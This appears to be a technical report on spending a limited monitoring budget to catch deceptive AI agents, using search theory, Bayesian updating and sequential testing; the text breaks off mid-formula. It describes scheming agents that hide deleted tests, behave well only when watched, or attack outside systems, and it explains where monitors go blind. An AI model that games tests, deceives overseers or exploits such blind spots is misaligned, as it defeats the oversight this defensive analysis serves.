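# How to spend a limited monitoring budget to find deceptive behaviour in AI systems

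## What does an overseer with a limited monitoring budget have to decide?

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files, calls other software and sometimes starts other agents, often with no person watching. Monitoring means reading what these agents do, during the work or afterwards, to catch the ones that misbehave. Close reading takes money and human attention, and the large AI companies now run far more agents than their staff could read closely, so an overseer has to decide where the effort goes. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI system. Navies searching for a lost submarine and tax offices choosing whom to audit have faced similar problems, and some of the mathematics they use applies here too.

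### What counts as deceptive behaviour

Deceptive behaviour here means that an agent hides its actions or aims, for example by deleting a failing test and then reporting that all tests pass. Openly refusing a task is not deceptive, and neither is breaking a test by accident and reporting the breakage, however much damage follows. Monitoring for deception is hard because a deceptive agent's visible output will tend to look like an honest agent's.

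Researchers worry most about scheming. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a scheming model as one that pursues misaligned goals (roughly, goals its developers did not intend) but cooperates in the meantime to avoid being modified or deleted. Such a model could behave impeccably in most of its transcripts. The paper places monitoring within AI control, the branch of safety research that assumes the model is misaligned and tries to keep harm unlikely anyway. According to the paper, a monitor can block an action in real time, flag a finished task for human review, or go through old logs. Only blocking can prevent the harm that action would cause, but the calculation of where to look is much the same for all three.

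### Why the overseer cannot check everything closely

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. If all of those researchers stopped doing research and only watched agents, at the speed the agents work, they would cover about a third of the activity.

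*AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Anthropic had around 30,000 agents working at any given time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An online monitor checks every action before it is executed, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today) puts the flag rate at one to two transcripts per thousand. If that rate and the weekly count cover the same set of transcripts, the second system reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a human sees one in every one to two million.

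Anthropic's online monitor checks every action, but only briefly, and careful review is scarce. A check that takes seconds is better suited to stopping a dangerous command than to recognising a plan whose steps each look ordinary. The block rate counts only what the monitor caught, so it doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

Capacity for careful review is limited outside the AI companies too. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe the costs for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. Keeping and processing a record of every reasoning step and every call to other software becomes impractical, and the records are held by several firms that do not share them. Automated classifiers that read model outputs in real time have added over 20% to the cost of running the model. Using a cheap check on all traffic and expensive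 analysis only on what it flags has since cut that overhead to about 1%. A person who knows the field then has to judge each alert. The Decoder reported that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

An incident can suddenly increase how much an overseer has to read. After OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators at the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

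### Looks, budgets and errors

A look is one unit of monitoring effort spent on one agent, one transcript or one period. The overseer can choose whichever unit is convenient, but the choice affects how much effort each look takes. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months, so a look defined as "read one whole run" nearly doubled in length for the longest runs. The budget is the total number of looks, or the total effort, available to the overseer, either overall or per period.

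The detection probability of a look, q, is the chance that it reveals deceptive behaviour that is there, and 1 − q is the overlook probability. The value of q depends on whether the look covers incriminating behaviour and whether the monitor recognises it. Suppose a deceptive agent does something incriminating in one transcript out of four, and the monitor recognises it four times out of five when it reads such a transcript. A look at one randomly chosen transcript then has q = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Even a perfect monitor would only raise q to 0.25. To do better than that, the overseer has to read more transcripts or choose them better.

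The opposite error is the false alarm, an accusation or alert against an agent that is not behaving deceptively. Even if a look raises a false alarm on only 1% of honest agents, looking once at each of 30,000 honest agents produces about 300 false alarms, six times the number of cases that Anthropic's system passes to humans in a week.

The overseer's policy is her rule for spending the budget. A fixed policy is a schedule that she writes before the first look and follows whatever she finds, such as checking agent A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, then repeating the cycle. An adaptive policy chooses each look based on what earlier looks found, so she might check B again on Wednesday if its transcript on Tuesday was slightly odd. If every look returns either "caught" or "nothing" and the search ends at the first catch, an adaptive policy has no advantage over a fixed one. She only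 has to choose another look when all the previous ones found nothing, so she can list the whole sequence in advance. Adapting starts to help when looks return graded evidence, or when several agents may be deceptive at once.

### What a clean look is worth

To use the results of looks, the overseer needs a rule for revising her opinion. The prior is the probability she gives to a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. Bayes' rule connects them. Write D for "the agent is deceptive", H for "it is not", and E for whatever the look showed. Then

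P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) / P(E)

and the same formula holds with H in place of D. Dividing the first formula by the second removes P(E), which is usually the awkward term, and leaves the rule in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E given D) / P(E given H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the agent is deceptive than if it is not. A ratio above 1 makes deception more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. To combine several independent observations, the overseer multiplies their ratios.

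Suppose an agent has a 10% prior probability of being deceptive, each look has a 0.2 probability of detecting deception if it is, and, for the moment, there are no false alarms. The prior odds of deception are 1 to 9. A clean look (one that finds nothing) has probability 0.8 if the agent is deceptive and 1 if it is honest, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8. Ten clean looks in a row have a ratio of 0.8 to the tenth power, about 0.107. The posterior odds are 0.107 to 9, a probability of about 1.2%.

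Counting agents gives the same result. If 100 of 1,000 such agents are deceptive, then after ten looks at each, all 900 honest agents and about 11 of the deceptive ones still have clean records. The deceptive agents are therefore 11 of the 911 with clean records, or 1.2%.

How far the probability falls depends heavily on q. Starting from the same 10%:

| Clean looks | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
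|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 0.13% | under 0.001% |

An overseer who believes that q is 0.2 when it is really 0.05 will report a risk of 1.2% when the right figure is 6.2%. She cannot discover the mistake from clean looks, because she expects them in either case. She has to estimate q separately, for instance by planting known deceptive behaviour and counting how often the monitor finds it. The less the planted cases resemble real ones, the less reliable that estimate is.

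Multiplying the ratios also assumed that each look has an independent chance of catching a deceptive agent. Suppose instead that q is 0.2 because the monitor can detect the trick used by one deceptive agent in five, but not the tricks used by the other four. The first look then catches 20 of the 100 deceptive agents, and the next nine catch none. That leaves 80 deceptive agents among the 980 with clean records, so the probability that an agent with a clean record is deceptive is 8.2% after ten looks, the same as after one. Real monitors presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, so repeating the same check with the same monitor is worth less than the table suggests, possibly much less.

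The overseer also has to account for false alarms. If a look flags a deceptive agent with probability 0.2 and an honest one with probability 0.01, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20. For the agent with the 10% prior, a flag raises the probability of deception to 69%. For an agent with a prior of one in a thousand, it raises the probability to only about 2%, so about forty-nine of every fifty such flags would be false. The flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, and the results differ because the priors do. The prior is often the number the overseer has the least basis for estimating.

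### Three agents, one of them deceptive

From here on, this report uses a small example in which an overseer has three agents, A, B and C, and knows that exactly one is deceptive, but not which one. Each look at an agent uses the same amount of her budget.

| Agent | Prior probability of being the deceptive one | Detection probability q per look |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
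| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A is the most likely culprit, but a look at A usually finds nothing even if A is guilty, whereas a look at C, the least likely culprit, nearly settles whether C is guilty. The next section discusses which agent should get the first look.

By Bayes' rule, looking at one agent also changes the probability that each of the others is deceptive. The priors for A, B and C are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. Suppose the overseer looks at A and finds nothing. That result has probability 0.8 if A is the deceptive one and probability 1 if B or C is, so A's 5 is multiplied by 0.8 and the ratio becomes 4 : 3 : 2, or 44%, 33% and 22%. C's probability has risen by two percentage points, although nobody has looked at C, because the three probabilities must add to one.

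### Four questions that need different mathematics

In the example as stated, the overseer only has to find out which of the three agents is guilty, a kind of problem that search theory studies. One of them is guilty by assumption, so the overseer needs no standard of proof and only has to decide the order in which to inspect them.

The overseer faces a different problem when she can't assume that any agent is deceptive. She may be monitoring a single agent that is quite possibly honest, and she has to decide whether she has enough evidence to accuse it or clear it, or should keep looking. She must balance the risk of accusing an honest agent against the risk of clearing a deceptive one. If she checks the tally after every look and stops as soon as it crosses her threshold, she will accuse honest agents more often than a calculation for a fixed number of looks would predict. Sequential testing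 provides rules that stay valid when she decides as she goes when to stop.

Both questions, and the figure of 1.2%, rest on the assumption that the agent stays the same from the first look to the last. If all ten looks came before the agent turned deceptive, they are no evidence that it is still honest. A long clean record can even make a change harder to detect, because averaging over the whole record dilutes the recent part that matters. Change detection methods address the question of when behaviour changed. They aim to raise an alarm soon after the change while keeping the rate of false alarms tolerable.

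An agent that can tell when a look is coming may behave well only while the look lasts. For those looks q is zero, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten clean results leave a prior of 10% unchanged. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. So far q has depended only on the monitor and the agent, so the overseer could estimate it and then rely on it. Now her policy also affects the numbers she used to choose it, and a search order that is best against a passive agent may catch nothing once the agent knows the order. In inspection games, the branch of game theory that covers this situation, the overseer chooses her looks at random, with probabilities that take the agent's best reply into account.

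## Where should the next look go?

To choose between A, B and C, the overseer has to weigh how suspect each agent is against how easily a look would expose it. Search theory combines the two in one score for each agent:

p × q / t

The overseer gives each agent a score of p × q / t, where p is the current probability that the agent is the deceptive one, q is the probability that a look catches it if it is, and t is the cost of the look. The score is the chance of a catch per unit of cost. She looks at the agent with the highest score. If she finds nothing, she updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and compares the scores again. The statistician David Blackwell found this rule. According to *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025), Black solved the same problem independently in 1965.

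The rule assumes that exactly one agent is deceptive, that looks raise no false alarms, that each look has an independent chance of success, and that the agent does not react to the search.

### Solving the three-agent example

The updating needs very little arithmetic. A clean look at an agent multiplies that agent's weight by 1 − q and leaves the other weights alone, as when the ratio 5 : 3 : 2 became 4 : 3 : 2. Turning the weights back into probabilities divides them all by the same total, which cannot change which score is highest. After m clean looks at an agent, the overseer can therefore use its original prior p and compute

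p × q × (1 − q)^m / t

Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) state the rule in this form in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*. When every look uses the same amount of the budget, a look's score is also the probability, judged before the search begins, that it will be the one that finds the deception. Adding the scores of the chosen looks gives the total probability of detection.

| Look | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Agent chosen | Detection so far |
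|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.160 | C | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.032 | B | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.032 | A | 0.410 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.032 | A | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.032 | B | 0.565 |
| 6 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.032 | A | 0.629 |

Taking turns (A, B, C, A, B, C) finds the deceptive agent with probability 0.597. The last look, a second one at C, adds 0.032 to that probability, while a third look at A would have added 0.064. If the overseer always checks the agent it currently suspects most, it looks at A, A, A, B, A, A, never checks C, and finds the deceptive agent with probability only 0.486.

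C, the least suspected agent, comes first because a look at it has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of ending the search, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a look at A. A clean look cuts C's weight to a fifth, and C does not come up again until the eleventh look. Clean looks at A reduce suspicion more slowly. After all six looks come back clean, three of them at A, A's probability has risen from 50% to 69%.

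C's lead over B is narrow. If a look at C cost 7% more than the others, B would go first, and if it cost three times as much, C would fall to sixth place. With a budget of six equally priced looks, swapping B and C would lose nothing, since both agents get their looks anyway. But the order matters when the budget might run out after one look, or when the agent is doing damage in the meantime.

If the overseer keeps looking until she finds the deceptive agent, Blackwell's rule takes 6.7 looks on average, always checking the most suspected agent takes 7.7, and taking turns takes 8.8. This reverses the earlier order of the last two policies. Taking turns does worse in a long search because a third of the looks still go to C long after C is almost certainly honest.

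### Why no other order does better

The proof compares neighbouring looks. Take any search plan and two consecutive looks in it, at different agents. The earlier look costs t₁ and makes the catch with probability g₁, judged from the start, and the later one costs t₂ and makes the catch with probability g₂. Swapping them doesn't affect catches that come before or after the pair. If the catch belongs to the look that used to come first, the overseer now pays t₂ more before making it. If it belongs to the other look, she pays t₁ less. The swap therefore changes the expected cost of the search by

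g₁ × t₂ − g₂ × t₁

which is a saving exactly when g₂/t₂ is larger than g₁/t₁. A plan that opens with A and then C, for example, saves 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 looks on average by reversing them. An overseer who makes every such swap ends up with the looks in descending order of score, which is Blackwell's order.

The argument requires sorting to keep each agent's looks in order, which it does because each clean look lowers the agent's score. It also requires all sensible plans to contain the same looks. They do, as Lidbetter explains, because a plan that stopped checking an agent forever would have an infinite expected cost if that agent were guilty.

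When all looks take the same time, the first n looks are the n highest-scoring ones, so the rule also gives the highest probability of detection for every budget. When looks take different amounts of time, the rule still minimises the expected time to find the agent, but it can leave time unused at the end of a fixed budget. Suppose three hours remain, and the only looks left are a one-hour look with a 0.16 chance of a catch and a three-hour look with a 0.30 chance. The rule picks the one-hour look because it has the better score. That leaves too little time for the three-hour look, which had the higher chance of a catch.

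### The link to the Gittins index

Blackwell's rule is an index rule, meaning the overseer scores each option separately and takes the highest. John Gittins showed that index rules are optimal for a much larger class of problems, called multi-armed bandits after slot machines. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses one of several options. The chosen option gives a reward and may change, while the others stay the same. An option's Gittins index is the best average reward per unit of time the player can get by using only that option and stopping at the best moment. In the standard version, which discounts later rewards, always playing the option with the highest index is optimal.

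Bui and colleagues trace the connection with search to a comment by Kelly on Gittins's 1979 paper. The agents are the options, and the reward of a look is its chance of making the catch. A clean look at A changes only A's weight, so the condition that other options stay unchanged holds. In general, calculating a Gittins index requires considering several steps ahead, because an option with a low reward now may have a high one later. In this search, each further look at an agent has a lower chance of making the catch than the last, so only the next look needs to be considered, and the index reduces to p × q / t. An overseer with 30,000 agents can therefore keep 30,000 scores and recalculate one after each clean look, instead of comparing whole sequences of looks.

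The short-sighted score, p × q, is not enough when early effort can make later looks better. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) models a searcher who can spend effort on raising the detection rate as well as on searching. Suppose our overseer could give up one of her six looks to study A's codebase, raising q for A from 0.2 to 0.5. Her remaining five looks would then find the deceptive agent with probability 0.76, compared with 0.629 for six looks without the study. An overseer who only compared scores would never choose to study the codebase, because the study itself does not detect deception and so scores zero.

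In a real group of agents, several may be deceptive, or none. If each agent's honesty is independent of the others', a clean look at A doesn't change the probability that B is deceptive, so the overseer updates each p separately. Looking where p × q is highest still catches the most agents on average when every look uses the same amount of the budget, because an agent's score falls after a clean look and drops to zero once she has caught it. With separate priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first six looks come in the same order as before if they all come back clean.

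The best order changes completely if the overseer has to name the culprit at the end, whether or not she has caught it. Nakai (1988), in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria*, describes a result by Kadane for this case. The best policy is to choose in advance the suspect she will name if the search fails, never look at that suspect, and apply the usual rule to the rest. In the example, she would spend her six looks on C, B, B, B, C, B and name A if she found nothing, which gives her a 0.973 probability of naming the right suspect. If she used the six looks in the table and named A after finding nothing, the probability would be 0.885. Elimination works this well only because the example assumes that one of the three is guilty. If all the agents might be honest, the same policy would condemn A whenever the search found nothing, though nobody had looked at it.

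### When effort can be divided

An overseer can divide some kinds of monitoring effort finely, such as computing time or the share of an agent's transcripts that a reviewer samples. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how to divide such effort while hunting submarines with the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group in the Second World War.

Suppose that effort x spent on an agent, if that agent is the deceptive one, catches it with probability 1 − e^(−ax). The constant a measures how effective the effort is. One unit has a detection probability of 1 − e^(−a), or 0.63 if a = 1, and further effort has diminishing returns. The overseer wants to choose the amounts x so as to maximise the sum over all agents of

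p(1 − e^(−ax))

while the amounts add up to her total E. A little more effort on an agent raises the sum at the rate p × a × e^(−ax), its marginal return. If two agents were receiving effort and their marginal returns differed, moving some effort to the one with the higher return would improve the plan. At the best allocation, all the agents that receive effort therefore have the same marginal return, λ, and those that receive none have a return no higher than λ. Solving p × a × e^(−ax) = λ for x gives

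x = (1/a) × ln(p × a / λ)

or zero when p × a is below λ. The overseer then sets λ so that the amounts add up to E.

Take three agents with priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a = 1 for each and a total effort of 1. If only the first two agents receive effort, the two logarithms must add up to 1, so

ln(0.6/λ) + ln(0.3/λ) = 1

and λ is the square root of 0.18/e, about 0.257. The third agent's return starts at 0.1, below 0.257, so it does receive nothing. The first agent gets ln(0.6/0.257), about 0.85, and the second gets about 0.15.

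| Allocation | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.385 |
| Everything on the top suspect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.379 |
| In proportion to the priors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.358 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.283 |

Dividing effort in proportion to suspicion does worse here than putting it all on the top suspect. The best plan puts all the effort on the first agent until the total reaches ln 2, about 0.69, when that agent's return has fallen to the second agent's 0.3. The third agent starts to receive effort when the total passes about 2.89. If a is the same for every agent and the search fails, all the agents that have received effort are equally suspect, because the optimal plan equalises p × e^(−ax) among them. Further effort is then split equally among them until another agent joins. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search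 plans* (2022) proves the corresponding result for searches over a continuous area.

The exponential curve is an assumption about the monitor. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered it fairly realistic in many military applications but saw definite drawbacks in others, and extended Koopman's theory. The general method is to gradually lower the minimum acceptable marginal return until the budget is used up. It also works for other curves if returns diminish from the start. Reading an agent's transcripts may well break that condition, because a reviewer can spend the first half hour understanding the task. Spending half an hour on each of ten agents could then catch nothing, when five hours on one of them might have worked.

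### The search for Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. French investigators worked out that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. Ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches in August 2009 and spring 2010 also failed. The investigators then asked a team of search analysts for a probability map of the wreck's location. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's method.

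The team's prior combined three scenarios, with a weight of 0.35 on a uniform distribution over the circle, 0.35 on a distribution drawn from nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at altitude, and 0.3 on a calculation that traced the drift of recovered bodies backwards through the currents. The team then applied Bayes' rule for each failed search, multiplying the weight of every searched place by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there.

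For the beacon search, the team estimated a 0.9 chance that the sensors would detect a working beacon within range, and a 0.8 chance that a given beacon had survived the crash. After allowing for the chance that the two beacons would survive or fail together, it put the overall chance of detection at 0.77, so every place the ships had covered kept only 23% of its weight. The analysts had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map assuming both had failed. On that map, the wreck lay in a high-probability area. The 2011 search started near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week, in an area the listening ships had covered thoroughly. One beacon recovered later gave no signal even with a fully charged battery.

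If both beacons were dead, their silence was no evidence of where the wreck was, so the multiplier should have been 1 instead of 0.23. In that case, the map that counted the silence as evidence undervalued the true location more than fourfold relative to places the ships hadn't covered. By the team's numbers, the chance that both beacons had failed was 0.16. So if the wreck was within range, the probability that both beacons were dead, given the silence, was 0.16/0.23, or about 70%.

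Stone and colleagues write that the likely failure of the beacons led to a long and difficult search. They also blame the lack of Bayesian planning in 2010 for a delay of up to a year, though they are not neutral on this because they made the map that succeeded. A published comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), expresses less confidence that a Bayesian analysis of the information available in 2010 would have led the search elsewhere.

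An overseer can build the same doubt into the three-agent example. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her monitor is blind to C's kind of deception, and otherwise it has q = 0.8. After one clean look, C keeps a weight of 0.072, instead of the 0.040 it would have if she had no doubt about the monitor, so it remains more suspect. But another look with the same monitor is worth only 0.026 instead of 0.032, because if the monitor is blind, it will miss again. She should switch to another method for C, as the searchers did when they replaced listening with sonar.

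### What happens when the prior is wrong

Koopman's allocation has a 0.385 probability of detection when averaged over the overseer's beliefs about which agent is guilty. Only one agent is guilty, so the true probability depends on how much effort went to that agent. It is 0.57 if the guilty agent is the first, 0.14 if it is the second, and zero if it is the third. Equal effort would have given 0.283 in every case. An overseer with little confidence in her priors might reasonably give up 0.10 in expected probability of detection for that guarantee.

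Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, proved that, under mild conditions, for any prior and its optimal plan, some other prior leads to a plan with a higher true probability of detection at every moment. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the better prior puts more probability on the target's true location, which the searcher would have to know to choose it. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, shows that nobody can maximise the true probability in practice, because the only plan that does so puts all its effort on the target from the start.

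Other results in the two papers are more useful in practice. If the prior gives the guilty agent a probability of zero, the plan never looks at it, and the true probability of detection stays at zero however large the budget. If the prior gives it any positive probability, the true probability of detection approaches 1 as effort grows without limit. In the Koopman example, the probability of detecting a guilty third agent is zero at a total effort of 1 and about 50% at a total effort of 5. The probability approaches 1 only if the monitor would catch the agent after looking long enough, so a monitor that can recognise only one trick in five never gets past a detection probability of 0.2.

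Analysts who disagree can average their beliefs and compute one plan, or compute a plan for each belief and average the plans. Hong gives cases in which averaging the plans has the higher true probability of detection, but which method does better depends on which analyst is right. Suppose there are two agents with a = 1 and a total effort of 5. One analyst is 99% sure that the first agent is guilty, the other puts the probability at 17%, and the overseer gives the first analyst three times the weight of the second. If the first agent is guilty, averaging the plans detects it with probability 0.98 and averaging the beliefs with probability 0.96. If the second agent is guilty, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.84. Averaging the plans gives the most confident analyst more influence over where the effort goes, so it helps only if her confidence is justified.

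Moderate errors in the priors only slightly reduce the chance of finding the culprit. If the three agents in the running example were actually equally likely to be guilty, the six looks chosen for priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would find the culprit with probability 0.679, compared with 0.690 for the best six looks.

Errors in q can also make the overseer overconfident, even when her choice of looks is nearly right. If q for C were really 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same six looks would catch the culprit with probability 0.509, close to the 0.520 for the best six. But she would believe the probability was 0.629, and after six clean looks she would put the probability that C is the culprit at 11% when it should be 33%.

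### Where an overseer of AI agents could get the numbers

An overseer of AI agents could estimate some of what the Air France team had to guess, because she has many similar agents and can run tests, whereas a lost aircraft is a single case that can't be repeated. To set the priors, she could start by having people closely review a random sample of transcripts, which gives a rough base rate of deceptive behaviour. She could then raise or lower that rate for each agent according to its permissions, its task, earlier flags from a cheap monitor, and how the underlying model behaved in safety tests. Finding no deception in the sample would not justify a prior of zero for any agent.

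She could also copy the Air France team's uniform scenario and reserve part of the prior for the possibility that her reasons for suspicion are worthless. If she spreads 35% of the weight equally over the three agents in the Koopman example, the third agent starts to receive effort when total effort reaches about 1.57 instead of 2.89. It still gets nothing at a total of 1, so on a small budget she would have to set aside some effort for it.

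She can estimate the detection probability, q, from planted cases, but a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If a monitor catches 16 out of 20 planted cases, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.92. Planted cases may also be easier to catch than real ones. Stone and colleagues had a similar problem estimating how visible the floating debris had been from the air. They used Coast Guard tables for a four-man raft, which was about the size of a piece of the aircraft's galley that searchers had found. Those figures made six days without finding any debris seem implausible, so they added a 0.7 probability that the air search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. They also capped their sensor estimates at 0.9, because experience showed that manufacturers' and operators' figures tend to be optimistic.

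An overseer could discount her own test results in the same way. If her monitor finds 80% of planted cases, but she thinks there is a 30% chance that real deception would escape it entirely, her first look has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of detecting real deception. Further looks with that monitor can never raise the total above 0.7. The sonar teams could also tell during the search that their equipment was working, because it kept picking up small objects such as oil drums on the seabed. Similarly, if a monitor regularly reports harmless oddities known to be in the transcripts, the overseer can be more confident that it is working, though not that it would recognise deception.

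## How much evidence is enough, and when may the overseer stop?

The overseer needs a standard of proof when the agent she is monitoring may well be honest. The simplest standard relies only on checks that find nothing suspicious.

### Ruling out a failure rate with clean looks

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction r of its transcripts, and the overseer reads n of them, drawn at random, with a monitor that never misses. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − r)^n. If n clean looks would have had a chance of 5% or less at failure rate r, she can rule out that rate, and any higher one, with 95% confidence. The number of looks she needs is

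n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

rounded up. For a failure rate of 1% the formula gives 298.07, so she needs 299 clean looks.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean looks for 95% confidence | Clean looks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires reading about 50% more transcripts, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower requires reading ten times as many. People who read 50 random transcripts a week, about as many as reach a human at Anthropic, would need six weeks to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and more than 1,100 years to rule out a rate of one in a million. At that rate, 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would still include 50 to 100 bad ones.

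The 95% describes the audit procedure, meaning that an agent that fails 1% of the time or more will pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that an agent that passed fails less than 1% of the time also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

The overseer needs more checks if her monitor misses some failures. If it recognises 80% of failures, a true failure rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and she needs 373 checks that find none. If it recognises half, she needs 598.

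One bad transcript is also enough to fail a plan that requires 299 clean ones. The overseer could have chosen a more forgiving plan from the start, with 473 transcripts and at most one failure, which has the same 5% error. But she can't start with the plan for 299, find a failure and then extend the sample to 473. That gives a bad agent two ways to pass, and an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time would now pass 7.6% of the time. To stop as soon as she has enough evidence, she needs a test designed for that.

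### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published such a test, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. The overseer chooses two error rates, α for accusing an honest agent and β for clearing a deceptive one. After each look, she multiplies the likelihood ratios of all her observations so far. She accuses the agent if the product reaches (1 − β)/α, clears it if the product falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise takes another look.

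Suppose the monitor flags 1% of an honest agent's transcripts and 5% of a deceptive agent's, and the overseer sets both of the test's error rates at 5%. The upper threshold is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the lower one is 1/19. A flagged transcript has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.01 = 5, and an unflagged one has a ratio of 0.95/0.99, about 0.96.

Two flags multiply to 25, which is enough to convict an agent if both come within the first eight looks. If there are only two flags in the first nine looks, the seven clean looks bring the product below 19, the threshold for conviction, and the overseer needs a third flag. She can clear an agent that never raises a flag after 72 clean looks. Each flag adds about 39 clean looks to that total, because it takes that many to cancel one flag.

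Logarithms turn the products into sums and make it possible to estimate how long the test lasts. A flag adds ln 5 = 1.609 to the running total and a clean look subtracts 0.0412. The thresholds lie at +2.944 and −2.944. For an honest agent, the average change per look is

0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.0412 = −0.0247

For an honest agent, the total ends at the lower threshold 95% of the time and at the upper one 5% of the time, so its average final value is −2.650. It changes by an average of −0.0247 per look, so reaching a threshold takes about 107 looks on average. For a deceptive agent, the average final value is +2.650 and the average change is +0.0413 per look, so it takes about 64 looks.

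Wald's shortcut assumes that the total lands exactly on a threshold, but a flag usually carries it well past. An exact calculation gives an average of 113 looks for an honest agent and 79 for a deceptive one. The overshoot also lowers the share of honest agents accused to 2.9%, from the 5% the overseer asked for, while the test clears 5.0% of deceptive ones. A test with a fixed number of looks would need 181 to keep both error rates within 5%, and would accuse any agent with five or more flags. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates as Wald's needs fewer looks on average, whether the agent is honest or deceptive.

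The saving is an average, and it depends on the agent being one of the two types the overseer had in mind. If an agent's transcripts raise flags 2.5% of the time, they give her almost no net evidence either way. She then needs about 160 looks on average to reach a verdict, and she accuses the agent a little under half the time.

The thresholds also don't depend on the prior. If the overseer tested 30,000 honest agents, she would accuse about 870. She can raise the upper threshold when deception is rare, or lower the bottom one when clearing a deceptive agent would be a disaster. Cutting β to 1% raises the number of clean looks needed to clear an agent from 72 to 111.

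An overseer with only 60 looks can never clear an agent under either setting. She can accuse it, but if she doesn't, she has no verdict. *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2019) studies this case and lets the investigator declare the result inconclusive when the looks run out. Without that option, an overseer would have to choose between "guilty" and "safe" after 60 looks, and would clear agents on evidence she would otherwise have called insufficient. In one version of the paper's problem, the investigator minimises the probability of wrongly declaring a system safe, while still recognising a safe system with at least a set probability. That suits monitoring for deception, where a moderate number of false alarms does less harm than one mistaken clearance.

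### Choosing whom to look at when looks are noisy

With several suspects, the overseer can also choose each check to gather the evidence she needs as fast as possible. Blackwell's rule does this when honest agents never trigger a flag, because the first flag then ends the search. If honest agents sometimes trigger flags, she has to gather evidence against one agent relative to the others.

Herman Chernoff gave the general theory in 1959. *Active Anomaly Detection in Heterogeneous Processes* (Huang, Cohen and Zhao, 2017) explains how his test works. At each step, the investigator takes the hypothesis that currently fits best and chooses the next experiment at random, using the probabilities that best separate that hypothesis from its closest alternative. Chernoff measured separation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio from one observation. His test is asymptotically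 optimal, meaning that its cost approaches the lowest possible as the tolerated error shrinks to zero.

Two of these divergences have already appeared in Wald's test. If g is the distribution of the monitor's reports on a deceptive agent and f is the distribution for an honest one, then D(g‖f) is the average evidence of deception from one look at a deceptive agent (0.0413 in the example), and D(f‖g) is the average evidence of honesty from one look at an honest agent (0.0247).

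Cohen and Zhao (2014), in *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection*, found a simpler rule for picking out one anomalous process among M. The overseer keeps a running total of log likelihood ratios for each agent. When she can look at one agent at a time, she looks at the leader, the agent with the highest total, if

D(g‖f) ≥ D(f‖g) / (M − 1)

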